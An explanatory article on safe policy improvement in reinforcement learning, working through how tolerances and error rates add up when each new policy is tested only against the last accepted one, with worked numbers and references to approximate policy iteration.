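# Repeated safe policy improvement: does the error add up when each new policy is tested only against the last one?

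## What does it mean to show that a new policy is no worse than the old one?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. A decision-making rule, or policy, is already in use, and someone proposes a replacement. The policy might choose drug doses or pick the advertisement each visitor to a website sees. Trying out a bad replacement can be costly or dangerous, so the policy's owners first want evidence that the new one will do about as well as the old one. Methods for safe policy improvement use records of the old policy's performance to guarantee, with high probability, that the new policy is at most slightly worse.

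Owners usually replace a policy more than once, repeating the procedure with a new candidate as new records come in. If each accepted policy becomes the standard for the next, the small losses and small risks from each step may add up, and after many updates the policy in use could be much worse than the one everybody trusted at the start. Whether this happens depends on details of the single step that are easy to overlook.

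### The guarantee

A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. The return is the total reward from one run of the policy. Returns vary by chance from run to run, and the value of a policy is its average return.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each customer request it resolves and 0 for each one it fails, so its value is its success rate. The original policy succeeds in 80% of runs, which gives it a value of 0.80. Its owners plan 20 updates. At each update, they will accept a loss in value of up to 0.02, called the tolerance (ζ). They also want at most a 5% risk that the test accepts a candidate with a larger loss, and this limit is called the error rate (δ). The baseline is the policy that a candidate must match or beat, which at the first update is the original policy.

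Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, state the guarantee in its usual form:

P( value of new policy ≥ value of baseline − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With the numbers above, the new policy must have a value of at least 0.78 with a probability of at least 95%.

The 95% refers to the randomness in which data are collected. If the owners repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with freshly collected records, at most 5% of the repetitions would put a policy below 0.78 into use. A repetition that keeps the old policy counts as a success, so a method that never changes anything satisfies the guarantee. Good methods find real improvements more often than poor ones while keeping to the 5% limit.

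The guarantee covers only the average, so a candidate that resolves more of the easy requests and fewer of the urgent ones can have exactly the same value as the baseline. The guarantee is also relative to that baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it presupposes a safe baseline, and that a method may meet it without improving anything, since it allows a loss of up to ζ. Their method adds a separate check that blocks actions too likely to lead to states the user has marked as unsafe.

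### Testing one candidate on fresh data

The most direct way to obtain the guarantee is to test the candidate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The user supplies an error rate and a floor, the lowest value that is still acceptable. For the customer-service agent the floor would be 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. (In their own experiments Thomas and colleagues set the floor at an estimate of the initial policy's value and subtracted nothing.) The algorithm then goes through four steps:

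1. It puts one fifth of the recorded runs into a training set and the other four fifths into a test set.
2. It searches the training set for a single candidate. Among the policies that seem likely to pass the coming test, it picks the one with the highest predicted value.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound for the candidate from the test set, meaning a number that lies below the candidate's true value with a probability of 95%.
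4. If the bound reaches the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays.

The arithmetic is simplest if the owners can run the candidate themselves. Suppose they run it 1,000 times and it succeeds 801 times. The standard error of a success rate near 0.80 is about 0.0126 at this sample size. The 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the observed rate, at 0.780, so the candidate passes. With 800 successes, the bound would be 0.779 and it would fail. The candidate's observed success rate therefore has to be about as high as the original's to show that the candidate is no more than 0.02 worse.

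The test is meant to avoid running the candidate, so the owners usually have only runs of the old policy. The algorithm therefore weights each run's return by the probability that the candidate would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old policy took them. If the candidate chooses some action with probability 0.8 where the old policy chose it with probability 0.5, that step contributes a factor of 1.6. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's value, but a very noisy one, because the factors multiply. Ten such steps in a row give a weight of about 110, so a handful of runs can dominate the estimate.

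With data like these, the choice of method for computing the lower bound matters a lot. Thomas and colleagues compared three. A concentration inequality makes no false assumption about the data, but it is very cautious. A t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve. A bootstrap redraws the data 2,000 times to see how much the average moves. In 100,000 trials on artificial data with a long upper tail, the concentration inequality never gave a bound above the true value. The user had allowed a 5% error rate, so this bound was stricter than necessary, which makes good candidates fail. The t-test's error rate began below 5% and approached it as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout. Neither method guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe".

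A cautious test can require a lot of data before it permits a change of policy. In their experiment with Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the concentration inequality never permitted a change with 50 recorded runs, but it did with 900. All three bounds also assume that the environment has not changed since the old policy collected the data. If customers start sending different requests, the guarantee becomes approximate at best.

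Without the split in the first step, the stated error rate would be wrong. Suppose the search considers only two policies and tests both on all the data. Each test can wrongly pass its policy with probability δ, and the algorithm errs if either does, so its true error rate can be as high as 2δ. A real search considers far more policies. Suppose ten candidates each have a true value just below the floor of 0.80, and each gets 1,000 trials of its own. The best score among them will be about 0.82 on average, by luck alone. If δ is 5%, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 40%. On fresh data, the winner's score will tend to fall back to 0.80, because it was chosen partly for its good luck. When a single candidate is tested on data that played no part in choosing it, the 5% error rate is correct.

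Another option is to keep all the data together and widen the bounds. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a separate scoring model picks the one it rates highest. A larger N means a higher score but not always a better answer, because the scorer makes mistakes and is more likely to pick an overrated answer when it has more to choose from. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy could rise with N and then fall. Schweisthal and colleagues compute a lower bound on the improvement over plain sampling for every N on a fixed list, and make the bounds wide enough that all of them hold at once with the required probability. Their rule picks the N with the highest bound, or returns to plain sampling if no bound is positive.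 The same data can then be used both to choose N and to test it. The guarantee is asymptotic, so the error rate approaches its target as the data grow but may be somewhat off at any given sample size. The user must also fix the list in advance and build the scorer from other data.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A second family of methods limits in advance how the new policy may differ from the old one, and has no final test. The best-known of these methods is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019).

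It addresses the problem of rare actions. If the old policy took an action only once or twice in a certain state and the outcome was good by chance, an ordinary learning algorithm will assign that action a very high value and build a policy around it. Laroche and colleagues saw this happen on a grid of just 25 squares, even with large datasets, and the resulting policies were sometimes catastrophic.

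SPIBB counts how often each action was taken in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, N∧, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The algorithm then builds a model of the environment from the observed frequencies and gives the remaining probability in each state to the well-observed action that looks best in that model.

Laroche and colleagues give an example of a state with four actions. The baseline policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and their estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The data contain too few cases of the first and fourth actions to trust their estimates, so SPIBB keeps their probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2, even though they look like the worst and best actions. It gives the remaining 0.7 to the third action, which has a higher estimated value than the second.

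For this procedure they prove the guarantee with the following tolerance:

ζ = [ 4·Vmax / (1 − γ) ] · √( (2 / N∧) · log( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − ( estimated value of new policy − estimated value of baseline )

Here Vmax is the largest absolute value a return can have, S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

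The long first part is an allowance for error in the model. The square root bounds how far the estimated probabilities and rewards of well-observed actions can be from the truth. It shrinks slowly as N∧ grows, and halving it takes four times as many observations. The factor in front converts an error about single steps into an error about the value of a whole run. This factor grows as γ approaches 1, because small errors then accumulate over more steps. It contains a 4 because the model can be wrong about both policies, by up to half of the allowance for each.

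The bracket at the end is the gain that the model predicts, and it is subtracted from the allowance. The predicted gain is never negative, since the baseline is one of the policies among which SPIBB chooses. If the allowance is 0.05 and the predicted gain is 0.03, then ζ is 0.02, the tolerance in the customer-service example. If the predicted gain is 0.08, then ζ is −0.03, and the new policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline by at least 0.03. SPIBB uses the same data to select the policy and to predict its gain, which the 2015 algorithm avoids by splitting the data. The guarantee still holds because the allowance holds simultaneously for every policy that SPIBB could have chosen, but the allowance has to be much larger as a result.

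On the grid of 25 squares, with four moves, a discount factor of 0.95, an error rate of 5% and a threshold of 20 observations, the allowance is about 128, although no policy can earn more than 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.02 would take about 820 million observations of every action that the algorithm may change. The theorem explains why copying helps, but its bound on the loss is too large to be useful here. The evidence for SPIBB on this task is experimental. At the same threshold of 20, even the average of the worst 1% of 100,000 runs stayed safe.

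*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the amount of data needed by using the fact that different situations often share one unknown probability. On an icy grid, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If the user knows which situations share a probability, the algorithm can pool their observations, and far more actions meet the threshold. On two of the test problems, pooling cut the data requirement by more than a factor of 100. It also made the bad runs worse, because one wrong estimate now affects many situations. Engelen and colleagues note that every observed loss stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is limited reassurance because the permitted ζ was about 2,895 in one problem and either 41 or 19 in another, depending on the threshold.

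SPIBB also needs to know the baseline's probabilities so that it can copy them. When the old policy is a group of doctors, nobody can write those probabilities down. Simão and colleagues prove that they can be estimated from the records instead, but the tolerance then grows by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs, and the error rate grows too. If the user allows 1% for the uncertainty about the baseline, a 5% error rate becomes 7%. Simão and colleagues saw little loss in their experiments, but *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) reports that SPIBB can do significantly worse with an estimated baseline. The two groups tested it on different problems, so both may be right.

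### Three meanings of "no worse"

People who report that a new policy is "no worse" than the old one may have run any of three different tests. Each compares the new policy's success rate with the old one's, and each may be labeled "5%".

- **Improvement shown.** The lower confidence bound on the difference is above zero. The candidate is better, with at most a 5% risk of error.
- **Non-inferiority shown.** The lower bound on the difference is above −0.02. The candidate may be worse, but not by more than the margin. "Non-inferiority margin" is the medical name for a tolerance, and a safe policy improvement guarantee with a positive ζ is a claim of this kind.
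- **No significant harm found.** A test for a decline did not reach significance. The candidate passes unless the data show that it is worse.

Suppose the owners give the baseline and the candidate 1,000 trials each. With success rates near 0.80, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 0.018, and 1.645 times that is about 0.029. The candidate must beat the baseline by 0.029 to show improvement and by 0.009 to show non-inferiority. It avoids a finding of harm if it trails by less than 0.029. The table gives the chances of passing when the baseline's true value is 0.80.

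| True value of candidate | Improvement shown | Non-inferiority shown (margin 0.02) | No significant harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | under 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.78 | 0.3% | 5% | 71% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| 0.82 | 31% | 74% | over 99% |

A candidate that is truly worse by 0.03 passes the last test half the time, because the 5% in that test limits only the chance of rejecting a candidate that is just as good as the baseline. Nothing limits the chance of accepting a worse one, and that chance rises when the owners collect less data. With 100 trials per policy instead of 1,000, a candidate that is worse by about 0.10 passes half the time. An owner who wants a candidate to pass therefore has a reason to collect less data, whereas under the other two rules less data makes passing harder.

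Under a strict test, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline shows non-inferiority only 30% of the time at this sample size. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 5,000 trials per policy. For tests that require improvement, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) argue in *CSPI-MT* that existing methods fall back on the baseline too often, possibly because their checks have too little statistical power.

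Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, make improvement easier to show by changing the candidate policies. Their learner can abstain on cases where near-optimal policies disagree, leaving those cases to the baseline. The candidate then differs from the baseline only where the evidence is fairly strong, which makes the comparison less noisy. They generate several such candidates, ordered from the largest departure from the baseline to the smallest, divide the 5% error allowance among them, and accept the first whose lower bound on improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. The method found improvements more often than its competitors with 1,000 or more data points, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer.

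The 5% is the risk that a bad candidate passes the test, not the share of bad policies among those that pass. That share depends on the mix of candidates tested. Suppose that 90 out of 100 candidates have a true value just under 0.78 and the other ten have a value of 0.82. The non-inferiority test will pass four or five of the bad ones and about seven of the good ones. More than a third of the accepted policies are then worse than the tolerance allows, even though each test kept to its error rate.

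### Two ways to repeat the step

After the first acceptance, the owners have to decide which policy to compare the next candidate against. A chained baseline is the most recently accepted policy, while a fixed baseline is always the original policy. Suppose the first accepted policy has a true value of 0.79, a loss within the tolerance. The second candidate then needs a true value of at least 0.77 under the chained rule and at least 0.78 under the fixed rule. If the first accepted policy has a value of 0.83 instead, the chained rule requires at least 0.81 and the fixed rule still requires 0.78.

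Thomas and colleagues let the user either move the floor in their algorithm to an estimate of the latest policy's value or leave it where it was. In the repeated version they tested, they kept it at the initial policy's value. Other methods have the chained baseline built in. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) keep each update within a neighbourhood of the current policy and prove that, under their conditions, the value never falls from one update to the next. SPIBB also tends towards a chained baseline in practice, because its proof requires the baseline to have collected the data, and once a new policy is in use, the new data come from that policy.

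## How far can a chain of accepted updates fall below the original policy?

Under a chained baseline, each candidate has to match only the last accepted policy, so the chain can lose value in two ways. A new policy may be slightly worse than its predecessor but still within the tolerance, or a test may by chance pass a policy that is worse than the tolerance allows. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats these as separate problems. It calls the first "bio-creep", a term from drug trials for the gradual loss that builds up when each new treatment has to match only the last accepted one. The second becomes more likely as the owners run more tests, because each test is another chance to let a bad policy through. Bio-creep can happen even if every test result is correct, so lowering the error rate does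 not change how far it can go.

### When every guarantee holds

Let V₀ be the value of the original policy and Vₖ the value after k accepted updates. If the first guarantee holds, V₁ is at least V₀ − ζ. If the second holds too, V₂ is at least V₁ − ζ, and therefore at least V₀ − 2ζ. Continuing in this way gives:

Vₖ ≥ V₀ − kζ

For the customer-service agent, the floor is 0.78 after one update, 0.76 after two and 0.40 after 20. An agent that used to resolve four requests in five may now resolve only two in five, although every update kept its promise. (The figures for this agent, here and below, are worked examples rather than published results.)

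If the tolerances differ, the floor is the original value minus their sum. SPIBB's tolerance can be negative. For example, if the original value is 0.80 and three updates have tolerances of 0.02, −0.03 and 0.02, the floor is 0.79.

The guarantees alone don't imply a higher floor, since a chain of policies that are each exactly 0.02 worse than the last satisfies all of them. But with 1,000 trials per policy, a candidate that is worse by exactly 0.02 passes the non-inferiority test only 5% of the time, so the owners would have to test about 400 such candidates to accept 20. If they tested only 20, they would accept one on average and end near 0.78. The need for so many tests would greatly slow the decline for a team that proposes one update a month, but much less so for an automated system that can propose hundreds in a day.

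Owners may prefer to state the tolerance as a share of the predecessor's value. If each policy must keep at least 95% of that value, the floor after k updates is 0.95ᵏ × V₀. After 20 updates, the floor is 36% of the original value, or 0.29. It is this low partly because the first update can lose 5% of 0.80, or 0.04, which is twice the tolerance in the running example. A tolerance of 2.5% starts at the same 0.02 as the fixed tolerance but leads to a higher floor, because the permitted loss shrinks along with the value.

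| Accepted updates | Floor if each may lose 0.02 | Floor if each may lose 2.5% | Floor if each may lose 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Under the fixed tolerance, performance can fall to zero after 40 updates. Under the proportional tolerances, the lower bound on performance never reaches zero, but at 5% it halves about every 14 updates.

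Bio-creep can still happen when every update must improve at least one of several measures of success. Feng and colleagues consider diagnostic software with two measures: the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 0.05 and at least one rises. In one of their simulations, each candidate is worse by 0.025 on one measure and better by 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates. Every step is acceptable, but after two steps both measures are 0.0125 lower than at the start. After 20 steps, both would be 0.125 lower.

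The same addition applies to methods that limit how much a policy may change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces SPIBB's all-or-nothing rule with a budget for shifting probability between actions in each state. Shifts towards or away from poorly observed actions use up more of the budget. The paper proves that, for policies that stay within the budget and look at least as good as the baseline in the estimated model, the loss is at most the budget multiplied by Vmax / (1 − γ), with probability 1 − δ. That limit is relative to one baseline, so if the baseline moves after every update, 20 shifts in the same direction can add up to 20 times the budget.

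Nadjahi and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, in which the baseline changes but the data stay the same. Some widely used learning algorithms keep each new policy close to the previous one. If they were run repeatedly on a fixed dataset, they would end at the policy that looks best in the estimated model, as they would with no limit on the size of each step. Safe policy improvement is largely meant to avoid deploying that policy.

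### When a test lets a bad policy through

The summed floor holds only if all the guarantees hold, and each of them may fail with a probability of up to δ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and for k tests it gives:

P( at least one guarantee fails ) ≤ kδ

With 5% per test, the limit is 25% after five tests, 50% after ten and 100% after 20, at which point it is uninformative. The 2015 article by Thomas and colleagues mistakenly put the limit for k rounds at 2δ, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to kδ.

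If the 20 tests are independent and each has exactly a 5% chance of error, all the guarantees hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one failure is about 64%. (The 36% in the proportional example matches only because that calculation also raises 0.95 to the 20th power.) The tests don't need to be fully independent, as long as each has an error rate of at most 5% whatever happened in the earlier ones. The first guarantee then holds with probability at least 0.95, the second with at least 0.95 given that the first did, and so on, so the probability that all of them hold is at least 0.95²⁰. Owners can meet this condition by fixing each candidate before collecting new data to test it. Thomas leaves open whether the product formula holds for the 2015 algorithm, whose tests all rely on the same training data.

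Reusing data can break the condition. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes how an algorithm that repeatedly improves a policy on the same records exploits errors in its own estimates, and how these errors grow from one step to the next. If 20 tests share one misleading set of records, several bad policies may pass in a row. Each test's error rate may also exceed 5%, because its data have already been used.

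Thomas and colleagues recommend a version of their algorithm that keeps old test data instead of discarding them after each accepted policy. This makes the guarantee inexact, but they expect the benefit of larger test sets to outweigh the bias. In their experiments, the observed error rate stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car and was zero on the other two tasks. However, they measured errors against a fixed performance floor, not against the last accepted policy.

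The figures of 64% and 100% also assume that all 20 candidates are more than 0.02 worse than their baselines, since a guarantee can fail only for such a candidate. If just four of the 20 are that bad, the union bound is 20% and the figure for independent tests is 19%. The sum kδ also limits the expected number of wrong acceptances, which is still useful after 20 tests because it means there will be at most one on average.

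### What remains when the tolerance is zero

With a tolerance of zero, each accepted policy must be at least as good as the last, so bio-creep is impossible and only wrong acceptances can cause a loss. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test that the new version beats the current one. It shows that if the error rates of all the tests add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change is an improvement and the value never falls. This guarantee uses the union bound, so the tests need not be independent, but each must keep to its error rate given everything that happened before. Twenty tests at 5% each add up to 100%, so owners who want a useful guarantee have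 to divide a smaller total among the tests.

The theorem limits how often a bad policy is accepted, but Wu and colleagues note that it does not rule out catastrophic losses. Accepting a policy with a value of 0.79 counts as one error, and so does accepting one with a value of 0.10. In the running example, large mistakes are much rarer than small ones because the error in an average of 1,000 trials closely follows a bell curve, which has very thin tails. With 1,000 trials per policy, a candidate that is worse by 0.01 passes a strict test for improvement about 1.4% of the time, and one worse by 0.05 passes about five times in a million. Owners who instead estimate a candidate's value by reweighting old records cannot assume the tails are this thin.

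A bound on the expected loss can account for the size of each loss. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) derives one for a chained baseline with a tolerance. It splits the loss from each accepted update into the part within the tolerance and the part beyond it. The first part counts in full whenever the owners accept the update. The second part counts for at most its size times the test's error rate, because a candidate whose loss exceeds the tolerance passes no more often than the error rate allows. The sum over all updates limits the expected fall from the highest value reached so far to any later value.

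Suppose each of the 20 candidates is 0.10 worse than the policy it would replace. Each passes with a probability of at most 5%, so its expected loss is at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, with 0.001 of that within the 0.02 tolerance and 0.004 beyond it. Over 20 tests the total is at most 0.10, so the expected final value is at least 0.70, though an unlucky chain could end much lower.

Experimental results can be far better than these bounds. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four artificial settings, with a 5% error rate for each test and no limit on the total. Between 3.35% and 3.95% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. For 40 independent tests of bad candidates, the figure could be as high as 87%. But many of the simulated candidates were real improvements, and a quick screening removed others before the main test. The test was also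 cautious and missed many small gains. Nearly all the wrongly accepted changes had no effect, and in each setting at most one of the 2,000 runs accepted a harmful change.

### What happens on average

The worst-case floor is 0.40, but the result the owners should expect depends on how good the candidates are before testing and how well the test separates the good ones from the bad. The following model, a worked example rather than a published result, combines both factors in one formula.

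Let a candidate's true change in value, compared with the current policy, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The test measures this change with a random error of standard deviation s, and the candidate passes if the measured change is at least c. For a non-inferiority test with margin m and a 5% error rate, c = 1.645s − m. The expected true change of an accepted update follows in three steps:

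1. Measured changes have mean μ and standard deviation σ = √(τ² + s²).
2. Among the candidates that pass, the average measured change is μ + σ·h(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ. Here h(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by the area under it to the right of z.
3. Only the share τ²/σ² of the excess over μ is real. The rest is luck in the measurement.

Together these give:

expected true change of an accepted update = μ + (τ²/σ)·h(z)

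With τ = 0.01, s = 0.018 (the error with 1,000 trials per policy) and m = 0.02, σ is about 0.0206, and a candidate passes if it measures at least 0.0096 better than the current policy. If candidates are on average as good as the current policy (μ = 0), those that pass measure 0.023 better on average. About 24% of that is real improvement, so an accepted update gains about 0.0054. If candidates are on average 0.01 worse (μ = −0.01), those that pass lose about 0.0028 each. If the mix of candidates relative to the current policy stayed the same, then over 20 accepted updates the agent would rise from 0.80 to about 0.91 in the first case and fall to about 0.74 in the second.

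The table compares this test with four other rules. The third and fourth rules ignore measurement error and look only at the measured change.

| Rule for accepting a candidate | Accepted if μ = 0 | Change per accepted update | Accepted if μ = −0.01 | Change per accepted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement shown | 8% | +0.0092 | 3% | +0.0012 |
| Non-inferiority shown (margin 0.02) | 32% | +0.0054 | 17% | −0.0028 |
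| Measures better | 50% | +0.0039 | 31% | −0.0045 |
| Measures at most 0.02 worse | 83% | +0.0014 | 69% | −0.0075 |
| No significant harm found | 92% | +0.0007 | 83% | −0.0085 |

Even the most lenient rule produces a gain when candidates are on average as good as the current policy, because any selection favors the better ones, but only the strictest rule does when they are 0.01 worse on average. The non-inferiority test breaks even when candidates are on average about 0.0066 worse. Increasing the spread of the candidates, τ, from 0.01 to 0.02 turns the non-inferiority test's average loss of 0.0028 into a gain of 0.0095, because there are more very good candidates to find. If τ is zero, all candidates are equally bad, so no test can help.

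Better measurement can increase the drift when the test tolerates small losses. Suppose the owners test 20 candidates with μ = −0.01 and τ = 0.01, using the non-inferiority test. The expected total loss is about 0.01 with 1,000 trials per policy, 0.02 with 5,000, 0.05 with 20,000, and 0.12 with perfect measurement. With little data, the test is hard to pass, so it rejects most of the slightly worse candidates. As measurement improves, it rejects fewer of them, until every candidate within the tolerance passes. With a tolerance of zero, perfect measurement would prevent any loss.

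In this model, a chain keeps falling only if the candidates get worse along with it. That can happen when each candidate is a modification of the current policy and most modifications do slight harm. It does not happen when candidates come from a source of constant quality, such as a separate team whose policies have an average value of 0.79. These candidates start out 0.01 worse than the current policy on average, and the chain tends to drift down at first. But once the current policy falls below about 0.797, the candidates are close enough to it that the average accepted update is a gain.

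### The same rule with different candidates

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested one acceptance rule with two sources of candidates. The policies were small language models answering school mathematics and science questions, and the candidates were edits to their written instructions. The rule accepted an edit whenever the score rose on a fixed set of 40 practice problems.

In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction at the start, so that one available edit would bring a large gain. The rule accepted about three edits per run. Between 30% and 42% of them brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems, but accuracy still rose by more than 50 percentage points on average. In the second experiment, no large gain was available. The rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points. These are averages over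 only five runs. The practice problems were also the same in every round, so overfitting probably added to the harm.

Gao and colleagues also found frequent errors alongside overall gains. They let language-model agents revise their own instructions, memory and working methods for 30 rounds, on three benchmarks with two models each. When the agents accepted every revision with a higher validation score, about 46% of the accepted revisions were not improvements. The agents still finished 8 to 36 percentage points above their starting level in all six settings. The largest fall along the way averaged about 5 points.

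Their own method used a tolerance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summed over 30 accepted updates, that would permit a fall of 3, three times the length of the scale. The largest fall averaged 0.05 percentage points. The summed tolerance was therefore useless as a forecast in these experiments, where large improvements were available. It would still be the relevant limit if the candidate policies became bad.

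Owners do not always control that supply of candidates, and bad candidates can arise without bad intentions. Feng and colleagues mention that manufacturers may simplify a model to make it cheaper or easier to interpret, developers may repeatedly overfit to their training data, and the training data may no longer represent the patients. In their simulations, performance under the chained rule fell steadily when candidates kept deteriorating in this way, but the rule had the best average performance of those compared when candidates alternately improved and declined.

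## When do later improvement steps undo earlier errors?

The summed floor, V₀ − kζ, leaves out any recovery between losses. This is right for a test that accepts or rejects whatever candidates arrive. But many learning algorithms build each new policy with a step that aims for the best possible policy. Earlier losses can then fade with further updates, and the total loss stays bounded no matter how long the chain gets.

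### Approximate policy iteration

Policy iteration is the classic example. It first computes the current policy's value in every state, which is the average return of a run that starts there. Then it takes a greedy step, switching in every state to the action that would be best if the agent followed the current policy afterward. With exact values, a greedy step never makes the policy worse, and repeating the procedure leads to the optimal policy.

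In large problems the algorithm has to estimate the values, which makes it approximate policy iteration. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, a greedy step can do only limited harm:

1. According to the estimates, the new action is at least as good as the old one.
2. The estimate may be ε too high for the state that follows the new action and ε too low for the state that follows the old one. Both states are one step ahead, so the discount factor γ reduces the effect. The new action is worse by at most 2γε.
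3. The new policy can repeat a mistake of this size at every step of a run. Later steps count less, and the discounted total is 2γε / (1 − γ).

Suppose γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values range from 0 to 10. One update can then lose at most 0.18, and 20 such losses would add up to 3.6. But Scherrer and Lesner (2012) explain in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that the distance from the optimal policy eventually stays within 2γε / (1 − γ)², which is 1.8 in this example. The simple sum reaches that limit after ten updates.

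The limit exists because each update also shrinks the old distance:

distance after an update ≤ γ × distance before it + 2γε / (1 − γ)

The second term is the loss from estimation errors. The factor γ in the first term comes from the greedy step. If the agent took the best action now and followed the old policy afterwards, it would fall short of the optimum only from the next step on, so the old shortfall would be multiplied by γ. In the example, an update can add 0.18 to the distance, but it also removes at least a tenth of the existing distance. At a distance of 1.8, the two effects cancel.

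The table gives the greatest possible distance from the optimal policy, measured in the state where it is largest.

| Updates | Losses of 0.18 simply added | Limit when starting at the optimum | Limit when starting 5 below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 4.68 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.17 | 2.92 |
| 20 | 3.60 | 1.58 | 2.19 |
| 50 | 9.00 | 1.79 | 1.82 |

No policy beats the optimal one, so in the long run no state's value can end more than 1.8 below its original value. If the original policy is more than 1.8 below the optimum in some states, its value in those states is certain to improve.

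Scherrer and Lesner describe a textbook problem in which the distance does approach the limit. The agent stands in a row of numbered positions. It can move one position closer to the end of the row for free, or stay and pay a penalty, which is larger further out. The best policy is always to move, and the algorithm starts with that policy. In each round, small errors in two of the estimates make staying look exactly as good as moving in one position, and the algorithm breaks the tie the wrong way. The next update corrects that mistake, but its effect on the estimates makes the next mistake bigger. While the agent gets stuck in one position, the next position out looks worse too, because moving from there leads to the place where the agent gets stuck. Staying in that next position then looks acceptable despite its larger penalty. After 20 updates, the agent gets stuck in only one position,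 but it loses 1.58 there.

### What the pull towards the optimum depends on

An accept-or-reject test has no factor γ, so the inequality becomes "distance after ≤ distance before + ζ", and the bound grows by ζ with each update until it reaches the end of the scale. Suppose that the customer-service agent could at best resolve 95% of requests, and that each new policy first closes a tenth of the gap to 0.95 and then loses at most 0.02. The gap can then never exceed 0.20, so the success rate never falls below 0.75. Without the assumption that each update closes a tenth of the gap, the floor after 20 updates is 0.40. The test cannot establish that assumption, because it compares a candidate only with the baseline and doesn't measure how close either is to the best achievable policy.

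To correct earlier errors, approximate policy iteration relies on its value estimates being within ε of the true values in every state and every round, including states that the agent almost never visits. A test of average return needs only one accurate estimate per policy.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit may be too loose to help. In the example, it allows an error of 0.1% of the value scale to cause a loss of 18% of that scale. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the long-run limit is 198, which is more than the whole scale of 0 to 100. *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) gives slightly higher limits for algorithms that estimate the value of each action directly. These are 2ε / (1 − γ) per update and 2ε / (1 − γ)² in the long run, or 0.20 and 2.0 with γ = 0.9.

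Much of the looseness comes from chaining steps together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a 1994 theorem by Singh and Yee about a single greedy step based on estimates of the optimal values. If those estimates are within ε of the true values, the resulting policy is at most 2γε / (1 − γ) from the optimum, or 0.18 in the example. Approximate policy iteration instead estimates the value of its own latest policy, so flaws in that policy affect the choice of the next one. If the policies settle on a single one, the limit is also 0.18. But according to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), approximate policy iteration in general stays within its long-run limit without necessarily settling on one policy.

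Scherrer and Lesner lowered the limit without requiring the policies to converge. Their agent keeps the last m policies and cycles through them, using each for one action, and the algorithm evaluates the whole cycle. Each greedy choice then controls only one action in every m, so a mistake in it recurs less often. The long-run limit becomes 2γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)], which is 1.8 with one policy, 0.95 with two and 0.28 with ten.

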